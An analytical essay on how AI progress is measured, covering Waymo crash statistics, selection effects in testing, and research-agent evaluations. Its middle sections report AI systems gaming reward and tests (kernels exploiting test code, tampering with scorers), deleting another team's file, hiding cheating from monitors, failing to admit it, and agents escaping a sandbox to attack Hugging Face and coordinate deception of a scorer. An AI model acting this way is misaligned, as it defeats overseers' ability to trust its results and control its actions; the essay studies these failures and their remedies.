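By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site tucson.com, describes a federal crash report from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Even one death means the 95% upper limit on the death rate is at least 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national figure of 1.09. The national figure includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't quite the right comparison for city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically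 significant result on deaths.

For more common harms, the evidence is much better. Waymo calculates that its cars had roughly 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Luck can't explain differences of that size, so the remaining doubts are about whether the comparison is fair.

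Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent in the same study, though in Austin the taxis crashed 4% more often than people did.

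Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection from some critics that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the other cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects instead that totals like these play down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams. His point is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding on injuries.

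### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because each version alone has too few for reliable statistics. The pooled figures show that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but not that the current version is safer.

Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier, or 4 million a week. The table shows how long it would take at that pace to show that a new version with a perfect record is no worse than human drivers.

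| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 69 weeks |

The first two rates are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the streets it uses, and the last is the national rate for 2013. Waymo's cars do have some injury crashes, so a realistic test for injuries would take about two million miles, or half a week. A company that updated its software every month would have results for injuries long before the next version and for serious injuries just before it, but it would never drive far enough on one version to get results for deaths.

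A fleet ten times as large would cut the 69 weeks to about seven. Besides the cost of the cars, this would expose more people to any fault before engineers could remove it. If they need two weeks to notice and correct a fault, today's fleet would drive 8 million miles with it and the larger fleet would drive 80 million. A larger fleet also can't speed up tests that depend on age, such as finding out what happens to a sensor after five years.

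How much a company has to retest depends on what it changed. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which checks engineers ran on which version of each component, so that changing a component marks every check that relied on it as out of date. This works well if engineers know what each component affects. But retraining a neural network that makes most of the driving decisions may change its behaviour in situations they did not mean to affect, so it is hard to tell which old results still hold.

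Waymo tests each candidate version against set criteria before release, and later uses the road data to check whether those tests are good enough. That seems the only practical approach if updates are frequent, but it makes safety depend on tests the company designs itself. New conditions also need new evidence. Waymo's figures cover only ordinary streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service to fix how the cars handled construction sites. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, said in a statement published by Infobae that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

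### Whether scarce real-world data will slow AI down

Transformer points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. If AI could learn that efficiently, it would need far less experience of the physical world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI researchers, human or automated, could develop a learning method this efficient inside a data centre.

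The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. AlphaZero's training method produced one network that mastered chess and another that mastered Go, though neither network could play the other's game. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for text, but it now also handles images, sound and robot control. A laboratory could therefore refine a learning method on some software tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few physical jobs, and keep the changes that also work there. The method would still need a little real data for each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would capture about 300 years of experience in four months.

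Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the knowledge needed for an AI takeoff exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that it would take months to record enough to begin and that the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, already has trouble finding experts. For example, the company can find few people to hire who are skilled enough at attacking models to help teach them to resist hidden malicious instructions.

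Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay AI that can do all of AI research. It also expects AI to struggle at first with methods it invents, because today's models learned existing methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and a new method would have none. Forethought thinks these problems would at most double the time a software intelligence explosion takes. It expects that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year.

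The claim that learning methods transfer between subjects is well supported, but it is less clear that a laboratory can find a method that learns from little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games to master each board game, and it could play them quickly because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly. The one-year estimate is even weaker because it assumes that companies will agree to share the records that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought discusses several reasons why they might refuse.

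Experience with robots also suggests that the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. According to Luo and colleagues, extra data from robots practising on their own often brings modest gains that level off, because successful attempts mostly repeat what the robot can already do. Recordings of skilled workers may be similarly limited. Experts rarely make beginners' mistakes, so 300 years of recordings might contain few examples of how to recover from them.

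Better learning would not shorten the tests for rare failures. An AI driver that learned from 20 hours of practice would still need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Governments have long experience of how people drive, so they give teenagers a licence after a short test. They have no such experience of a new AI system, and every copy of it would have the same faults.

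### Simulators and automated laboratories

Simulation can help with rare failures because a test can begin just before the dangerous moment. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A fleet on the road would have to drive billions of miles to encounter a few dozen such situations. However, the reconstructions include only crashes that people have had, and an AI driver may fail in situations that people handle easily.

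A simulator can also be wrong about the physics. In PlayWorld, a robot practised inside a model of the world learned from real recordings. After long practice, its scores in the model were still rising while its success rate on real hardware fell, because it had learned to exploit the model's small errors. Some real trials are therefore needed to show when simulated ones have stopped helping. Simulation can still replace many real trials when the two are mixed well. EmbodiRSI, a system that practised in simulated versions of the places where the robot worked, succeeded at 83.1% of real tasks after 10 real demonstrations for each, while a comparison system succeeded at 75.0% after 200.

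Where no simulator is accurate enough, robots can run the real experiments. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It used earlier results to choose each batch of experiments and completed 688 experiments in eight days. The best mixture it found was six times as active as the one it started with. The robot saved time by working through nights and weekends, but the reactions took as long as they would have for a person. This kind of automation suits searches through many short experiments but does little to speed up a five-year study of a drug's effects on patients.

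## What happens to a test when thousands of variants are selected by it

The robot learned to exploit errors in PlayWorld's simulator. Any evaluator can fail this way, and the risk grows with the number of variants a laboratory tries.

Noise is random error, which would make the same variant score a little differently on another set of questions. Bias is error that always points the same way, such as a judge's preference for long answers. An exploitable flaw, such as a file of correct answers that an agent can open, lets a variant score well without doing the task. Researchers call the use of such flaws reward hacking. Asking more questions reduces noise but doesn't fix a biased judge or an open answer file.

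### Luck among a thousand variants

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a new variant is truly one percentage point better. By convention, a test should report a difference that isn't there at most 5% of the time, and should detect a real one 80% of the time. If each model answers its own independent questions, the number of questions per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.01² ≈ 25,000

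Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that must separate the two scores for them to count as different, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed to detect a real gain 80% of the time. The second bracket adds the variance of a single answer from each model. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, detecting a half-point gain takes about 100,000 questions. With only 500 questions, two models' scores must be about five points apart to count as different.

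Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models disagree on one question in ten, about 7,800 are enough.

If the laboratory tests 1,000 variants that are no better than the original, about 25 will pass as improvements, because the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and half of the false alarms favour the variant. If ten of the 1,000 are truly one point better, the test passes about eight of them as well as about 25 useless ones, so only about a quarter of the apparent improvements are real.

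A laboratory can screen out variants that pass by luck by raising the threshold or retesting the winners. To keep the chance that even one useless variant passes down to 2.5%, it has to raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06, which takes 75,000 questions per model. That is only three times as many questions, even though there are a thousand times as many chances for a variant to pass by luck. Retesting requires fewer additional answers. If the 33 winners each answer 25,000 new questions, about six real improvements and fewer than one useless variant remain, and the total number of answers rises by only 3%. However, the retest has to wait for the first result, so it adds a step to the cycle.

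Two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting weights produce slightly different models, so part of a variant's score is luck. Adding test questions cannot remove this luck. Averaging it out requires training each variant several times, which for large models costs far more than adding questions.

### Selecting by an imperfect score

With a perfect evaluator, the best of 1,000 variants is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations better than the average one. Suppose instead that each score is the variant's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves. The variant with the top score is then probably good and also probably overrated. If the errors vary k times as much as true quality does, the winner's expected lead is:

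apparent lead = 3.24 × √(1 + k²)

true lead = 3.24 / √(1 + k²)

| Spread of errors compared with true quality (k) | Apparent lead of the best of 1,000 | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

If error and true quality vary equally, the winner appears 4.6 standard deviations better than average but is actually 2.3 better. Trying more variants still helps, since the highest-scoring of 10,000 would actually be 2.7 better. But a laboratory that reports the winner's score as its progress overstates its improvement by a factor of two.

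The formula does not distinguish noise from bias, but the two have different effects over several rounds. With k at 1, ten rounds of 100 variants would produce apparent gains of about 35 standard deviations and true gains of about 18, if each round starts from the last winner and improvements do not get harder to find. If the errors were noise, a new test of the final variant would give a score of around 18, because random errors do not carry over from one test to the next. If the errors came from a judge who likes long answers, each round's variants would inherit the last winner's wordiness, and a new test by the same judge would still give a score of around 35.

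Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never enormous. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous, because very large ones are rare but do occur. Suppose an error twice as large is four times as rare. If the laboratory tests 100,000 variants instead of 1,000, the largest error will typically be ten times as large, while the best true quality rises only from 3.2 to about 4.4 standard deviations. With enough variants, the top score nearly always belongs to whichever one has the largest error, and that variant is no better than average. The expected true gain then shrinks towards zero as the search grows. Since the average change to a well-tuned program makes it worse, a laboratory in this position could do 100 times as much testing and end up adopting something worse than it started with. (If true quality also has a heavy tail, selection can still find the best variants.)

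In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a learned evaluator fails under selection. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. Asking people to judge every stage would have taken too long, so they used one large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell.

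When they simply picked the best of n answers, the large model's score fitted this curve:

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how hard the selection is, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value when d is α/β. If it peaked at 100 answers, it would return to its starting value at about five million, though the fit can't be trusted that far out. Larger reward models trained on more data gave a higher peak. The systems in the experiment were tiny by today's standards, so its constants are only of historical interest, but it showed that a laboratory can select past the peak without any sign of it in the score it is monitoring.

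### Programs that beat their test

A search for faster training code can also find programs that fool the timer and the correctness checks. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on Nvidia chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the standard software, PyTorch. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that he expected the gains from AI-written kernels to compound.

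Outside users could not reproduce the speed-ups. One of them examined the kernels and found that, in some cases, the search had found a memory fault in the test code that let a kernel avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI confirmed this and added that the search could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Nobody had told the system to cheat, but kernels that skipped the work looked fastest, so the search kept them and built on them.

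The company's researchers later measured the effect of such flaws on KernelBench, a widely used benchmark in which METR had already found problems in about 40 of 250 tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new version of their search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

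Cheats cause especially damaging, heavy-tailed errors in test scores. Honest work makes a kernel perhaps one and a half times as fast, while a cheat makes it look a hundred times as fast, so a single cheat outranks every honest variant. Across 200 tasks, one fake 100-fold speed-up raises the mean speed-up by about 0.5.

KernelBench's maintainers have since repaired it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several common cheats, including programs that contain a new kernel but never use it, and programs that do nothing and get credit for a correct answer left in memory. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, because a kernel that passes on one input size may fail on others.

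A laboratory that selects variants by a flawed test can also discard honest programs that followed the instructions. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, includes nine problems with ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. In one, the expected answer is an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent has almost no way to pass except by copying the expected answers into its program or altering the tests. Agents cheated much more often on these nine problems.

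### How often agents cheat, and why a low rate is still too high

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

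OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the models that cheated least could be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks.

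Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated 11% of the time and the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A rate from either test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on a laboratory's own research tasks, where the incentives to cheat may be quite different.

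Even the lowest cheating rate is a problem in a large search. Suppose each variant has the same chance of cheating, independently of the others, and any variant that cheats outscores all the honest ones, as happened with the kernels. The table gives the chance that at least one variant cheats, which is also the chance that a cheating variant wins.

| Chance that a variant cheats | 10 variants | 100 variants | 1,000 variants |
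|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 62.8% | 99.99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Someone who uses a model for a single task can reasonably accept a cheating rate of 0.8%, but a laboratory that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 variants would almost certainly pick a cheat unless the cheating was detected first. Without detection, the rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 to keep that risk to 5%. These estimates assume the worst case, in which a cheating variant always outscores the honest ones. On many tasks, cheating gains little or nothing over honest work.

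Variants are also not independent when agents can talk to each other. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Agents can use a shared forum, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, to pass on exploits as easily as good ideas.

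Detecting cheating helps, but asking the agent is not a reliable way to do it. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss cases. All five leading models tested cheated. When researchers asked them afterwards, the models admitted less than half the time that they had done something wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

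If a monitor caught 95% of cheats, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would still have about a one in three chance of getting at least one cheat past it in 1,000 variants. The missed cheats would be those the monitor is worst at recognising. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. A laboratory that discards every variant it catches and trains on the rest should expect the same effect.

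### Why no automatic check can be perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a better automatic check cannot solve the problem in full generality. In their model, an AI system and every proposed replacement are programs. A gate is an automatic procedure that takes the current program p and a candidate q and always finishes with a decision to accept or reject q. The true score J of a program depends on everything it would do if it could run without a time limit, so J may be impossible to compute. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, meaning J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts all of them.

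No gate can be both. For the proof, let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate, which it runs on itself, and then it does the opposite of what would justify the verdict:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the current program, so the gate has accepted a false improvement.
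- If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is better, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the last century that a program can refer to its own code.

Moser and colleagues show that several workarounds fail. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in any list that contains one doesn't help, because the list can include a candidate that fails exactly when the gate picks it. Letting the gate flip coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because a computer could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect gate without coins. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate it misjudges harder to find but does not remove it, and a system that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a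 person, but that is not evidence that people do better.

For a single gate, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, as the paper acknowledges. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every other program, any non-trivial question about what that program does. Programmers have still tested software usefully in the decades since, so the new theorem is weak evidence that automatic checks will slow AI research. A laboratory can miss some real improvements as long as it finds enough of them and accepts few false ones. The new theorem doesn't show how often a gate would fail on the candidates that agents actually propose.

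The gate can again make a perfect decision if strict limits narrow the question it has to answer. Suppose it considers a fixed number of candidates and limits the time for producing and running each one. It can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the current program within the time limit. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed for a single candidate, so it times out and scores 0.

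But the gate's guarantee now covers only the timed score, and the true score can fall while the timed score rises. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks in a test correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each round's new version solves one more task within the limit but no longer solves another.

| Round | Tasks solved within the limit (measured score) | Tasks solved eventually (true score) |
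|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts all five updates because each raises the measured score, yet the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of the updates involves cheating or self-reference. Moser and colleagues constructed this chain to prove that such a decline is possible, so it isn't evidence that such declines are common. But it is easy to imagine a laboratory that tests coding agents on one-hour tasks steadily selecting for agents that give up on anything longer.

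### What the remedies cost

An obvious remedy in the ten-task example is to test occasionally with a longer time limit. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory replaces its 20-day evaluation with a five-day test in nine rounds out of ten and a 60-day test in the tenth. The average evaluation time falls to 10.5 days a round. But the long test may expose a fault from the first round, forcing the laboratory to discard nine rounds of work.

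A held-out test is a set of questions that the laboratory keeps back during the search and uses only on the winner. It takes one extra evaluation and estimates the winner's score on questions of that kind without the inflation that comes from selecting lucky variants. But if the same faulty judge or test code scores the held-out questions, a variant that benefits from its flaws can do just as well on them. The CUDA Engineer's most serious exploit was in the test code, so new inputs alone might not have exposed it.

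Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. For a model that is 80% accurate, a score on 2,500 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points. If a laboratory uses the test to choose among 100 equally good variants, the winner's score will be about two points too high. Scores also become inflated, though more slowly, when researchers check the held-out score after every round and drop the changes that lowered it. Leaked answers can have the same effect. NIST, the American standards agency, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks by finding information they were not supposed to have. Its staff confirmed each reported case by reading the transcripts.

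Writing new questions for every round would prevent both problems, but it takes time. At ten minutes a question, the 7,800 questions needed to detect a one-point gain between two models would take 1,300 hours, or about a week for a team of 30. That fits into a 100-day cycle but would take up most of a ten-day one. An AI system could write the questions in minutes, but if the same model also proposes the variants, it will probably overlook the same things in both jobs.

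Running several evaluators in parallel takes more computing but hardly any more time. If each evaluator's errors vary as much as the variants' true quality, averaging the scores of four independent evaluators raises the top-scoring variant's true lead over the average of 1,000 variants from 2.3 standard deviations to 2.9. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when all four are language models trained on similar text, the lead rises only to 2.5, and adding more evaluators could not raise it above 2.65. Averaging also protects poorly against cheating, because one fooled evaluator can give a score high enough to outweigh the others. Requiring every evaluator to pass a variant is safer but rejects more real improvements. If each of four evaluators independently passes 90% of the good variants, only 66% pass all four.

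Quick first tests, like AlphaEvolve's, also save time. Each kernel takes at least a minute to compile and check on a chip, so Lange and colleagues first had language models look for errors in the code, which they did with 73% to 82% accuracy, depending on the kind of error. In each round, the system wrote eight kernels and tested only the four that these models rated highest. This halved the number of chip tests without weakening the final check, since every kernel the search kept had still run on real hardware.

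Reviewers can also inspect the winners, starting with the best. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) applied this method to Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, an automatic review examined the fastest kernel that had passed the tests. If the review judged it to be a cheat or found that it merely called existing PyTorch functions, the review moved on to the next fastest. When one in ten of the top candidates is genuine, this takes about ten reviews per problem, far fewer than reviewing the whole archive. But the reviews can't start until the candidates are ranked, and if people do them, the total review time grows as cheating becomes more common.

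Preventing a system from modifying its evaluator takes almost no time. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, its weights and the software around the model, but not the sealed evaluator that scores the result. Sealing the evaluator stops a variant from tampering with its own score, but the variant can still learn what the evaluator rewards, as Anthropic's agents did from the returned scores alone.

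Formal proof removes the most doubt. A proof that a fast kernel gives the same answers as the slow original covers every possible input, and it holds no matter how many variants the search tried before finding that kernel. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from the top of the list. Checking a finished proof is usually quick, but finding one is hard. A laboratory that requires proofs therefore shifts work from evaluation, where variants queue, to generation, where thousands of agents can look for proofs at once.

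A proof that a kernel is correct is useful only if the statement it proves defines correctness properly. Fast kernels round numbers slightly differently from slow ones, so Lange and colleagues accepted answers that matched to within 0.00001. The statement would have to allow such differences without allowing real mistakes. The proof also wouldn't cover speed, so a variant that made the timer record too short a time would still pass.

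Requiring proof also rules out some real improvements. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires such proof misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a candidate is better may require proving that the old program would never have succeeded, however long it ran, and for some programs no such proof exists.

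Nobody can write down most of what people want from AI as a statement to prove. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops in 22 fields, and 53 of them rely on something a computer can test, simulate or reproduce.

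## Who can judge research that has no automatic test

A computer can time a new kernel in about a minute, but no program can measure whether kernels were worth working on that month. Hugging Face's team ran an experiment to find out whether scientific papers would improve SmolLM3, and had the answer in a day and a half. No test scored the team's decision to study that question, so they will probably never know whether a better one was available.

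Other research decisions can be checked eventually, but too late to guide the next round. For example, only a large training run shows whether a method that works on a small model also works on a big one. The decision to give up on an idea is even harder to score. After a month of failed experiments, the idea may be wrong, or the experiments may have been too weak to show that it works, and a researcher who stops won't find out which. Researchers call skill at such decisions "research taste".

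People usually judge research that has no automatic test, and they often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

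In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, with test suites, trained reward models and language models that judge other models' work in between. They reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators whose verdicts come with a guarantee and call a trained or prompted evaluator without one a "judge". Studies cited in the survey support ranking self-assessment last. They found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. When models revised literary translations, they mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and were less consistent at fixing the meaning.

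The ranking covers only part of research taste. It shows how far to trust a check on a finished result, but Chen and colleagues say it does not apply to the earlier choice of what is worth checking. A better evaluator would therefore make it faster to judge results, but it would not help anyone decide what to study.

### Two research questions given to agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

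The researchers took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model work on a computer by itself. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, more credits for renting chips, and full access to the web.

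The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

The agents handled the engineering with little help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and people had to fix only one fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

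The agents misjudged what their experiments showed. One planned 42 hours of exploration for the personality question but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches to the alarm on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of looking for another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal workings don't help in building such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example". Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea and moved on to less ambitious ones, so rejecting ideas on weak evidence left them with the dullest one.

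The agents also received plenty of criticism from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found, such as the hand-picked personality traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. A reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts, because there was no good paper to accept. The rejections therefore don't show that AI can already recognise bad research and only needs to learn to act on that judgement.

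Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of how often agents fail. With 95% confidence, they rule out only a success rate above 78%. The logs are more informative, especially since Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw much the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. But it found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, which was a clear improvement.

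The test may have been too harsh. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had more time and far more computing power. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had found nothing. The core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it openly discusses this as a possible bias. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan about the results, replied that the study had tested OpenClaw as much as the model, because budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring also depend on the software. The objection is fair, and one repeat in other software only partly answers it. Still, the graders' main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning, which more computing power would not have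 fixed.

### Research taste with a score and without one

Newer models are much better at designing experiments, at least when they can see a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts each a fixed AI research problem and 40 hours on one H100 chip. Participants could only describe experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out, to keep programming skill out of the comparison. *TasteVal* measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task.

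Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. Efficiency among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, scored 0.84, so it was nearly as efficient as the best experts. Here it could check its progress in minutes, whereas with the papers it had to judge its progress for itself. The tasks were also very different, so the lack of an automatic score may not explain the whole gap in performance.

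Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score more directly by hiding it on four of their eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few for statistical significance, and the human experts used for comparison could see the score, so hiding it might have lowered their results too. If hiding the score halves a model's efficiency and the recent trend continues, the loss equals only about three months of progress, which is the best argument against treating the lack of a score as a lasting obstacle.

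It applies only to designing experiments, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. The models also got good results without much originality. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'. People were better at recognising when a gain might be luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any smaller gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

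The evidence is less favourable when agents have to choose what to investigate. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers, propose five small follow-up experiments for each and rank them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The agents' first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote down first did about as well, so the ranking added little to the order of writing. Agents also tended to write down the obvious experiments first. Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, who might do no better.

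Two other studies do compare models with people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to write. The models reached only 18% of the human level in matching the papers' ideas. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the models' low score isn't a sign of valuable originality.

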